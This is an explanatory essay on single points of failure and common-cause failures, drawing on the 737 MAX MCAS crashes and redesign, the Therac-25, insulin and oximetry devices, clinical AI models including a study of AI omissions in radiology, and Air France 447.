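| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left vane compared with right | About 20° higher | About 20° higher | 59° higher |
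| First MCAS movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Stick shaker and disagreeing speeds and altitudes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crew's response | Trimmed, then cut off the motor | Trimmed repeatedly | Trimmed partly, cut off the motor, apparently reconnected it |
| Outcome | Landed | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

Investigators disagreed about the causes of the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report gave a single probable cause, MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs in response to a false sensor reading (quoted in Fear of Landing, *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*). US investigators wanted the report to also name the crew's management of the emergency as a cause. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments after the Ethiopian report left them out. Neither side disputed that a false reading from one sensor had triggered MCAS.

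### How one sensor came to be enough

Under the single-failure rule, one faulty vane should not have been able to bring down an aircraft. Boeing's safety assessment allowed MCAS to rely on a single vane because of the severity rating it gave a malfunction of the system.

Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer the maximum amount a single command allowed. In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS for low speeds. Pilots tried the new version in a motion simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

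The rating depended on what pilots would do. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that a crew would readily recognise an unintended stabilizer movement by feeling a heavier column, seeing the trim wheel turning or noticing a change in flight path. It assumed they would immediately trim the movement out, without needing a special procedure or unusual skill. If the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabilizer and follow a procedure that includes the cutout switches. This response briefly adds to the crew's workload but brings the aircraft under control, whereas the same malfunction can be catastrophic if the crew do not respond this way.

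The NTSB explains that a hazard's rating determines the requirements the equipment must meet. Boeing had to show that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. Such a hazard can usually occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on single failures does not apply. The illustrative sensor that misreads once in 100,000 hours would just meet that limit, but it would exceed the limit for a catastrophic hazard by a factor of 10,000. Because pilots were expected to respond, Boeing could use one vane where the rules would otherwise have required protection against its failure.

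Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. Engineers moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, but they did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading as the cause. The aircraft also uses that angle to calculate airspeed and altitude and to trigger stall warnings. The airline pilots therefore had to deal with a shaking control column and contradictory instruments as well as the stabilizer movement that the simulator pilots had faced.

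Relying on one sensor was acceptable only if pilots responded promptly, but when that sensor failed, it set off alarms that made a prompt response less likely. This problem could not be found by an assessment that examined the stabilizer's movement separately from its cause. When Boeing reviewed the altimeter problem in 2004, it had also counted on pilots to step in.

### Too many alarms

In September 2019, six months after the second crash, the NTSB reported that Boeing's assumptions "did not adequately consider and account for" the effect of several simultaneous alerts on the pilots. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew who landed safely trimmed against MCAS several times before using the cutout switches, and worked through three checklists.

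Each alert was a reasonable response to the data its system received. A stick shaker should operate when the angle of attack is dangerously high, and pilots need to know when their airspeed readings disagree. But the alerts called for different procedures, and none identified the sensor as the common cause or the stabilizer as the most urgent problem. The NTSB compared this with Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. Its crew received a series of failure messages that did not help them work out that the airspeed probes were blocked.

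The NTSB also criticized the FAA, whose 1988 guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately but gave no clear directions about multiple alerts. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had warned that no methods existed for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but certification did not require manufacturers to use them.

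The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. In two, one for the MAX and one for all other US-certified airliners, it said that manufacturers that had counted on immediate and correct action by pilots should consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as expected. It also asked the FAA to warn foreign regulators about the problem. In the other four, it asked the FAA to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, write those methods into its rules, set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and require such systems.

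The NTSB did not recommend a second sensor. Boeing was already changing MCAS by then, and the NTSB was concerned that the same assessment process was still in use for other aircraft.

### Why this was not complacency

Nobody had told the Lion Air crew that MCAS existed, so they could not have been complacent about monitoring it. They noticed its effects immediately and spent most of the flight fighting them. Euronews (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigation blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and found that pilots had never learned how to respond quickly to such a malfunction.

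The Ethiopian crew's case is less simple. According to the NTSB, Boeing had given every MAX operator information about MCAS four months before their flight, and the pilots discussed the cutout switches. They may have managed the emergency badly, as US investigators thought, but the recorder shows that they had too much to deal with at once, at low altitude. It contains no sign that they had stopped paying attention to the automation.

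Telling pilots to be more vigilant would have been a poor remedy on the MAX, because the pilots already knew that the nose was dropping. They had to work out why and choose the right procedure from several, while holding a heavy control column and listening to a false stall warning. On flight 1951, by contrast, a pilot who noticed the falling airspeed in time only had to add power.

### The redesign

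The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had changed how MCAS worked:

| Feature | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Acted on one vane's reading | Compares both vanes and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| Repetition | Could act again five seconds after each use of the trim switches | Acts once each time the angle of attack becomes high |
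| Authority | Further movements could add up without a limit | Stops while pilots can still control the nose with the column |
| Disagreement alert | Worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge | Standard on every MAX |

The 5.5-degree threshold is a compromise. Two healthy vanes can differ slightly because of manufacturing tolerances and differences in airflow on the two sides of the nose, so a tighter limit would shut MCAS down unnecessarily. The errors on the accident aircraft, about 20 and 59 degrees, were far above the threshold. The check would miss an error of 5 degrees, and it would also miss an error of any size if both vanes were wrong by the same amount.

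For readings that pass the comparison, the software takes the middle value of the left angle, the right angle and the angle it used last time. If the last value was 3 degrees and the vanes now read 2 and 6, it uses 3. This prevents one vane that is swinging back and forth from making the result swing too.

As with the altimeters, a disagreement between the vanes does not show which one is wrong, so the redesigned software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. This is a good solution only because the aircraft can do without MCAS. FAA pilots flew the MAX with the whole function disabled to confirm that it could still fly and land safely. If an aircraft needed a function continuously, its designers would have to find a third source of information to settle the disagreement.

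MCAS can still run on a single sensor if the air data unit detects an electrical fault in the other, which the software then ignores. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If that happened, MCAS could make only one movement of up to 2.5 degrees. This is much safer than the original design, in which a false reading could cause repeated movements.

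The separate "AOA DISAGREE" alert warns pilots when readings from the angle-of-attack vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than ten seconds, but MCAS no longer depends on the crew reading it.

Boeing and the FAA found a second way for one fault to move the stabilizer. An extremely unlikely failure inside a flight control computer could produce false trim commands, and the crew would have had to step in quickly. The two computers now check each other's commands, and if the commands differ for a total of one second, one computer can block the other. Boeing also had to reroute wiring in 12 areas so that a short circuit could not move the stabilizer.

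These changes follow from the FAA's decision that safety must not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. That decision reversed the original assumption about pilots. The agency's review found no other single failure in the system that could lead to a catastrophe.

Boeing and the FAA still tested the new design with pilots, this time including false angle-of-attack readings. Four airline crews each flew at least four of seven failure scenarios in a simulator. Such tests can reveal a confusing alert or checklist, but they can't show that pilots are reliable enough to stand in for a sensor. Even if all four crews had handled four scenarios perfectly, those 16 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%, at 95% confidence.

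### The safeguard due by 2029

The 2020 redesign stopped a false angle-of-attack reading from repeatedly moving the stabilizer, but the same reading could still set off the stick shaker and distort the airspeed and altitude displays. Those effects were a large part of what had overloaded the crews.

A further safeguard, the enhanced angle-of-attack system, addresses those effects. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes how the system checks whether each vane behaves as it should at particular moments. A working vane swings briefly to a high angle as the aircraft lifts its nose for take-off, then settles near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. A vane that a bird has hit may jump to a very high angle and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice. If a vane fails any of the software's five checks, the system blocks its data or replaces them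 with a default value, and an "AOA FAIL" message shows the pilots whether the left or right vane is at fault.

These checks can show which vane is wrong, which a comparison between the two cannot. They could also catch two vanes that are wrong in the same way, if both behave oddly during one of the software's checks. As a backup, pilots get a switch that silences a false stick shaker. Canada's regulator had already required a way to do this when the MAX returned to service.

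Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 for failures of the sensor, and say the new checks would have caught every failure they found. This is encouraging, but it is the manufacturer's own analysis, and it is weaker evidence that the checks would catch new kinds of failure, especially if the engineers designed them with some of the same cases in mind.

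US law now requires the safeguard across the MAX family. In December 2022 Congress waived a deadline that would have held two MAX models awaiting FAA approval, the 737-7 and 737-10, to a newer standard for cockpit alerts. In return, as Air Freight News reports in *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*, Congress required airlines to retrofit their MAX aircraft with the safeguard within three years of the 737-10's certification.

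The FAA (2026) approved the 737-7, with updated flight-control software and crew alerting, on 3 August 2026. On 20 October it certified the 737-10, which has the enhanced angle-of-attack system. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) gives the resulting deadlines as October 2027 for newly certificated aircraft and October 2029 for those already in service. After the first deadline, the FAA may not issue a new MAX its first airworthiness certificate without that system or an equivalent, and after the second, airlines may not operate an older MAX without it (FAA, *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes*, 2025).

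Boeing plans to build the system into every new MAX and to offer a retrofit for the rest. In late 2026, airlines may still fly their existing MAX aircraft without it, and the final deadline falls eleven years after the crash of Lion Air flight 610.

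## Single points of failure in clinical AI

Engineers can look for single points of failure in a hospital as they do in an aircraft. In a clinical system, the component that fails may be a safeguard, a measurement, a model or a supplier. There is often more time to protect a patient than to recover a stalling aircraft, so the outcome depends a good deal on who could notice the failure and how soon. Several of the best-documented cases involve conventional software and sensors, not AI.

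### One safeguard: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the US and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government records.

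The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because the cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. The filter sat on a turntable, along with the magnets that spread the beam in electron mode. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a highly concentrated beam could reach the patient.

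An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which block the beam unless the equipment is set up correctly. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The two machines shared some code, including one of the errors that contributed to the Therac-25 overdoses. That error injured nobody on the Therac-20 because the hardware interlocks limited its effects.

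AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and did not justify the number.

The operators sat outside the treatment room and relied on a display. In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the radiation therapy machine stopped after five seconds and the display read "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was normal practice after such a pause, and did so after each pause until the machine shut itself down after the fifth. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

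Operators had some reason to think pressing the key was safe. The machine's radiation detectors could not handle such a concentrated beam and gave a low reading when the dose was enormous. Harmless stoppages were also common, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified to hearing about "so many safety mechanisms" in training that an overdose seemed virtually impossible.

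Patients were the first to notice the overdoses. The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver its beam without spreading it, the company's engineers answered three days later that it could not. The patient's pain was evidence from outside the software, but nobody had planned to use it as a check. AECL found a software problem only after the fifth overdose, more than ten months after the first.

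After the Hamilton overdose, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It claimed that its new design was at least 100,000 times safer, but it had fixed the wrong problem. A consultant hired by the clinic recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position, and Canadian regulators asked for one too. AECL did not install one, and four more patients received overdoses.

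After the sixth Therac-25 accident, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL, the manufacturer, also added a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, even if the pulse came from a software error that nobody has found.

Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should treat software as a single component, so that no one software error can cause a catastrophe. On that view, ten safety checks inside one program may amount to one channel. In a later article, *The Therac-25*, Leveson notes that software often controls even the hardware backups that remain, and a backup offers little protection if the faulty program can switch it off.

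### One measurement: glucose and oxygen

Automated insulin delivery leaves a person with diabetes fewer decisions to make. A sensor worn on the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. If the sensor reads too high, the pump may deliver too much insulin, which can make the person confused or unconscious. If the sensor reads too low, the person gets too little, and their glucose rises.

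Abbott's sensors have given readings that were too high and readings that were too low. In 2024 the company recalled some FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that read too high, with two reported injuries, according to a diabetes newsletter from the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2024). The FDA gave that recall its most serious classification.

The second problem was far larger. In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, all from one production line, could read too low. About 3 million had gone to the US, and roughly half of those had expired or been used. By then Abbott had reports of 736 severe events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, none in the US. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026.

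These reports describe harm associated with the sensors, but they do not prove that a wrong reading caused each case. The published totals also do not separate people with automated pumps from people who chose their own doses, so it would be wrong to cite the seven deaths as deaths from automated insulin delivery. Some users probably had pumps, since Abbott's *Frequently Asked Questions* for British customers includes instructions for finding the sensor's serial number on one. But the recall notice describes mistakes made by people, such as skipping insulin or eating too much carbohydrate.

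An automated insulin pump can make a false glucose reading harder to notice. Suppose a sensor always reads 60 milligrams per decilitre too low, and the software aims for 110. The software will cut the insulin until the sensor reads 110, when the person's true level is 170, and the display will show excellent control. A person choosing their own doses can make the same mistake, but each dose gives them a chance to wonder why they suddenly seem to need so little insulin.

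A fingerstick test with a separate meter would expose the error within a minute, but the sensors are meant to replace that test for most treatment decisions. The FDA and Abbott advise people to use a meter when readings do not match their symptoms or expectations. In the example, the reading of 110 matches what the person expects, and a true level of 170 may cause no symptoms. Larger errors are easier to feel, though perhaps not during sleep.

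The pump itself can also fail. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) describes a speaker fault that could stop insulin delivery from some of Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 pumps. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the company recalled some of its Mobi pumps a year later because they could falsely detect a blockage. When this happens, the pump sounds an alarm and suspends insulin until the user responds.

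| Fault | Likely effect on insulin | Warning to the user | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libre 3 reads too high (2024) | Too much | Symptoms only | 2 injuries |
| Libre 3 and 3 Plus read too low (2025) | Too little | Symptoms only | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths |
| t:slim X2 speaker fault (2025) | Delivery stops | Pump error | 59 injuries |
| Mobi false blockage (2026) | Delivery stops until the user responds | Alarm | 1,248 serious injuries, no deaths |

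The totals don't show which fault is most dangerous, because the devices have different numbers of users and different rules for counting injuries. But the last row does show a limit to Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. The Mobi fault was obvious to anyone awake and within earshot, yet it reportedly caused serious harm to more than a thousand people. A false detection by the blockage alarm, itself a safety device, was enough to interrupt treatment.

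Pulse oximeters estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining light through a finger, and they tend to read too high in people with darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. The comparison used recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour.

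An oximeter reading that is a few percentage points too high matters more when other systems depend on it. NEWS2, the early warning score used in British hospitals, normally gives three points for an oxygen level of 91% or less and one point for 94% or 95%. If a patient's true level is 91% but the oximeter shows 94%, the score is two points too low. A total of five calls for an urgent review, so a patient who should score six would score four and might wait. With the same error, a machine that automatically adjusts oxygen to hold the reading at 94% would keep the patient's true level at 91% while the screen showed a steady, satisfactory number.

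An arterial blood test would reveal the oximeter's error, but it requires a needle, and staff are less likely to order one while the oximeter's reading looks normal. Nurses may notice fast or laboured breathing. The error also persists, so a patient whose oximeter reads too high today may well have the same problem tomorrow.

### One model: what silence means

The Epic Sepsis Model is a program in a widely used electronic health record that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those that involved sepsis (1,709 of 2,552).

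Those figures do not make the model a single point of failure, because doctors and nurses were also looking for sepsis and treated many of the patients it missed. It would become one on a ward where staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient was safe. In the Michigan data, the absence of an alert lowered the chance of sepsis only slightly, from about 6.6% across all stays to 5.4%.

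*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) also used Michigan data but found a different problem. When it excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act, the model's ability to rank patients by risk fell to about the level of guessing. Some of the model's apparent skill therefore came from data that existed because a doctor already suspected sepsis, and that would be missing if the doctor did not.

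Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The Michigan results do not establish how well that version performs. Because training is local, a good result at one hospital is also limited evidence of how well it will perform at another.

A sepsis model is at least designed to detect the condition that matters. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested what happens when a model is asked about something other than the dangerous finding. Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule (a lump) and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Shin then gave each scenario to four general-purpose AI models with three different instructions. When asked to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time.

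Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% and 9% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, mentioned it in 48% and 53%. When told to report only the nodule, all four models omitted the dangerous finding every time.

The last result is not very surprising, because the models did as they were told. The work-up instruction is more worrying, since a doctor might well phrase a request that way and would expect a colleague to mention a collapsed lung. Shin compares this to experiments on people, including one in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla on the scan. The comparison is fair as far as behaviour goes, and it makes no difference to the patient whether the cause was obedience or something like inattention.

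In a smaller set of 24 scenarios, more capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-5 omitted the dangerous finding in every usable answer, although only nine answers to the work-up instruction were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding in at most 9% of cases, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83%, even when the instruction forbade it. A hospital that changed its model could therefore lose a protection it had never listed as a requirement, and a test that scored only the nodule work-up would not reveal the loss.

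Shin gave GPT-4o mini's narrow reports and the original descriptions to a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked it to flag anything critical that was missing from the reports. It found the omitted danger in all 24 scenarios and raised three false alerts on 24 other scenarios with no hidden danger.

With samples this small, the second model could miss up to about 12% of such findings (95% confidence). False alerts may be the larger practical burden. If 10 of every 1,000 scans contain a dangerous finding nobody asked about and the false-alert rate holds, a reviewer would get about 124 false alerts along with the 10 real ones. None of Shin's three false alerts reported an acute finding that wasn't there, so they might be quick to dismiss, but the UCSF overdose shows the danger of staff getting used to dismissing alerts.

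The scenarios were written descriptions, and other AI models judged the answers. Shin also tested chest images with a star or disc pasted onto them, and found omissions there too. Neither test measures how often this happens in a working hospital. A radiologist who reads the whole scan would probably catch the omission within minutes. If the model's report is the only one, the time before anyone notices depends on the disease. A collapsed lung may become obvious the same day, while a tumour in a rib could go unnoticed for months.

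### A model inside the operating room

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. A Reuters investigation, reprinted in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly the three years before the change. After the change, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

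In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One report describes a punctured skull base. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. The lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters reported them.

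The rise in reports is weak evidence against the AI. The FDA warns that such reports are often incomplete, can duplicate one another and cannot establish a cause. It is also impossible to tell whether the rate went up without knowing how many operations used TruDi in each period. The maker says the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plots a path between two points. The AI could cause a wrong instrument position, but so could the tracking equipment or a poor match between the scan and the patient.

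Whatever caused these injuries, a wrong position on such a display would be hard to catch. A surgeon can compare the display with the view through an endoscope, but that view may not show an artery behind bone. In the lawsuit over one of the strokes, the patient's lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's records showed no awareness of being near the carotid. If that is true, the injury was the first sign of any error in the display. Surgeons would not always refuse a suspicious-looking suggestion, either. In an experiment summarised in STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong AI suggestions about where to cut.

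### Scans that wait, and scans that nobody reads

Some clinical AI determines what a person will look at, and when. A common use is to move scans with a suspected emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a mistake causes only a delay. The length of that delay depends on what the software does with the scans it classifies as harmless.

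Suppose nine scans arrive per hour, at random, and one radiologist reads ten per hour on average. If software marks 20% of scans as urgent and 60% as probably normal, standard queueing formulas give the average waits below.

| Arrangement | Emergency that the AI recognises | Emergency that the AI takes for normal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, scans read in order of arrival | 54 minutes | 54 minutes |
| AI moves urgent scans up | 7 minutes | 66 minutes |
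| AI also moves "normal" scans down | 7 minutes | 84 minutes |
| AI reports "normal" scans by itself | 3 minutes | No radiologist reads it |

Moving scans up seems worthwhile here, because each emergency the software recognises waits 47 minutes less and each one it misses waits 12 minutes longer. Moving scans down adds another 18 minutes to the delay. The delays would be longer in a department with a bigger backlog, where a scan at the bottom of the list might wait until the next day.

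The last row differs from the others because it removes the person who would have found the mistake. It also gives the radiologist far fewer scans, which shortens the wait for other patients, a real benefit where radiologists are scarce. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software of this type, ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that they are normal. If it overlooks a small tumour, the next chance to notice it comes when the patient has another X-ray or develops symptoms, perhaps a year later.

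Software that filters alarms has the same weakness. Medtronic, which makes implanted heart monitors, uses AI to reduce false alerts and acknowledges that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms. Reuters found at least 16 reports to the FDA claiming that these monitors had failed to recognise an abnormal rhythm or a pause. Medtronic told Reuters that only one was a real miss and that no patient was harmed. Incident reports are a poor measure of these errors because people can report a missed rhythm only if they find out about it.

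### One supplier

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could examine. The affected services included some that staff use directly in patient care, such as health records and imaging.

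When a hospital computer system goes down, staff notice without having to be vigilant. A blank screen cannot mislead a doctor the way a plausible wrong number can, and staff can switch to paper within minutes if they have the forms and know how to use them. An outage causes harm through delay and through the loss of whatever the hospital can no longer do without the computer. That loss grows as staff get out of practice, or as a department cuts staff because software now does some of the image reading.

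A hospital can depend on a single supplier without realising it. Three AI products from three companies may all receive their scans through one image archive, run in one company's data centres or display their results in one health record. A list of a hospital's medical devices would not have included the CrowdStrike software, because it was not a clinical product.

### Checking an invented system input by input

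In *Radiation oncology at crossroads*, Bakhtiari (2025) describes a hypothetical radiotherapy case in which AI software outlines a patient's organs so that the beam can avoid them, but leaves a gap between the brainstem and the spinal cord. The team sees the gap while positioning the patient and stops the treatment. They can recognise the error because the two structures are continuous in every living person. A smooth outline a centimetre out of place would be much harder to spot.

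A designer can look for such errors in advance by listing every input, supposing that each in turn is wrong but plausible, and asking what would contradict it before the patient came to harm. A wrong value is plausible if it passes the software's own checks, as minus eight feet did on flight 1951. A contradiction counts only if it comes from a source that does not depend on the wrong value and would reach someone who was not already suspicious.

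A hypothetical AI system recommends the next dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing if it builds up in the blood. It uses the patient's weight, a blood test of kidney function, the time of the last dose and the drug's level in the blood. A pharmacist approves each recommendation on a screen that shows the same data.

| Input | Wrong but plausible | Result | What would contradict it |
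|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity | Another patient's record is open | Dose meant for someone else | Barcode scan of the wristband |
| Weight | 154 kg for a 70 kg patient, because someone typed pounds | Dose 2.2 times too high | Weight from an earlier stay, if there is one |
| Kidney test | Normal result from before the kidneys worsened | Doses too close together | Next routine blood test, perhaps after another dose |
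| Time of last dose | Recorded as 08:00, given at 12:00 | Next dose four hours early | **Nothing** |
| Drug level | Too low, because fluid from a drip diluted the sample | Dose raised when it should stay the same | **Nothing** |
| The recommendation itself | 50% too high, with every input correct | Overdose | **Nothing** |

The table includes the last row because a model can be wrong even when all its inputs are right, and its recommendation is an input to the pharmacist's decision. The final column omits the pharmacist because their screen shows the same incorrect weight that the software used, 154 kilograms. They might well notice a strange dose, but 770 milligrams is the correct dose for that weight at 5 milligrams per kilogram.

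Each marked row needs a second source of information. The infusion pump's own log could supply the time of the last dose. A repeat sample from the other arm would reveal a diluted one, and staff could limit repeat samples to cases where the level looked surprisingly low for the dose. An ordinary dosing formula, kept separate from the AI, could catch a recommendation that is 50% too high. If two sources disagree, this system can stop, as the redesigned MCAS does, because the next dose of gentamicin can usually wait while someone finds out which is right. An insulin pump that stopped for every disagreement would create a new danger.

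Unmarked inputs can also be single points of failure. A patient who has never been to the hospital has no earlier weight on record, so for that patient the weight should be marked too. The next kidney test can serve as a check only if its result arrives before the next dose.

Radiotherapy departments already have much more thorough methods than the table. Bakhtiari names two, the risk analysis in the TG-100 report and system-theoretic process analysis, which also examines how people and machines control one another. The table covers only one wrong input at a time and omits any input that nobody thought to list, such as the hospital clock that both the software and the pump might use to record the time of a dose.

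## Why two channels can fail together

If a hospital's dosing software and infusion pumps take the time from the same clock, staff cannot detect a clock error by checking the software against the pumps' logs, because both are wrong by the same amount. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several channels fail from one shared cause. Such failures limit how much safety a second sensor, computer or AI model can add.

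### Comparing and voting

Comparing two channels reveals a fault but not which channel is wrong. If the computer then shuts the function down, as happens with the redesigned MCAS, a fault in either sensor will stop it. If each sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, the pair will disagree about once in 50,000 hours.

Designers who need a function to keep running usually add a third channel and combine the three outputs by voting. A common rule is to use the middle value. If three sensors read 3, 4 and 20 degrees, the computer uses 4, so the bad reading does little harm. The computer can also drop a channel that differs too much from the other two.

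A vote works as long as no more than one channel is wrong. If two are wrong in the same way, they outvote the correct channel, which then looks faulty.

### The beta factor

The figure of one double failure in 10 billion hours, for two sensors that each fail once in 100,000 hours, depends on their failures being independent. The beta-factor model is a simple way to drop that assumption. It supposes that a fraction *β* of each sensor's failures comes from causes that affect all the sensors at once, and that the rest are independent. If *λ* is the failure rate of one sensor, the hourly rate at which both fail together is roughly

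*βλ* + ((1 − *β*)*λ*)²

Suppose that *β* is 5%. Shared causes then produce one double failure in 2 million hours, and coincidences produce one in about 11 billion hours. The pair fails together some 5,000 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. Over the 170 million hours flown by the previous generation of 737, that would mean about 85 double failures, where independent channels would probably have had none.

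| Arrangement | Bad readings prevail, if failures are independent | Bad readings prevail, if 5% share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Two sensors, compared | 1 in 10 billion hours | 1 in 2 million hours |
| Three sensors, majority vote | 1 in 3.3 billion hours | 1 in 2 million hours |

If sensors fail independently, three voting sensors give bad readings slightly more often than two, because any of three pairs can fail together, but they keep working after one sensor fails. If the failures share a cause, adding a third sensor barely changes the rate of bad readings, because in the model that cause makes all three fail together.

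Making each sensor ten times as reliable makes independent double failures 100 times rarer but shared failures only ten times rarer. Meeting the target of one in a billion with the original sensors would require a *β* of about 0.01%. At that rate, engineers would need to collect around 10,000 sensor failures to see one shared failure, so they have to estimate *β* partly by judgement.

The model also leaves out what the failed sensors read. The computer can detect a failure from a shared cause if the sensors disagree, but not if they agree on a wrong value.

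### Air France 447: three probes in one cloud

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft measured its airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air, and these sensors gave conflicting readings during the flight.

The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, describes how the flight control computers handled the three airspeed readings. Normally they used the middle one. If one reading strayed too far from the other two, they rejected it and averaged those. If the remaining two then differed too much, the computers rejected them as well and switched to a reduced control mode, in which the system no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. The autopilot also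 needed at least two sets of air data that it accepted as valid.

Each probe had an electric heater, and three independent computers controlled the heating. The BEA found no fault in those computers and concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes. This can happen at high altitude when crystals enter a probe faster than its heater can clear them. Separate controls cannot prevent that kind of blockage, because the limit is the heater's capacity.

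The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, followed by the autothrust. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the speed on the standby instrument fell moments later. The computers had correctly detected that the readings were unreliable, so control passed to the two copilots. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier.

The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to set a known nose angle and engine thrust and then work out which readings were wrong, but the crew did not apply it. The copilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other copilot said they had lost the airspeed readings, read out the failure messages in no clear order and asked several times for a descent.

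The left speed reading recovered after 29 seconds, and all three speed readings agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The original fault had therefore cleared more than three minutes before the aircraft hit the water. By the time it cleared, the stall warning was sounding continuously and the copilot was still raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then fell and never recovered from the stall.

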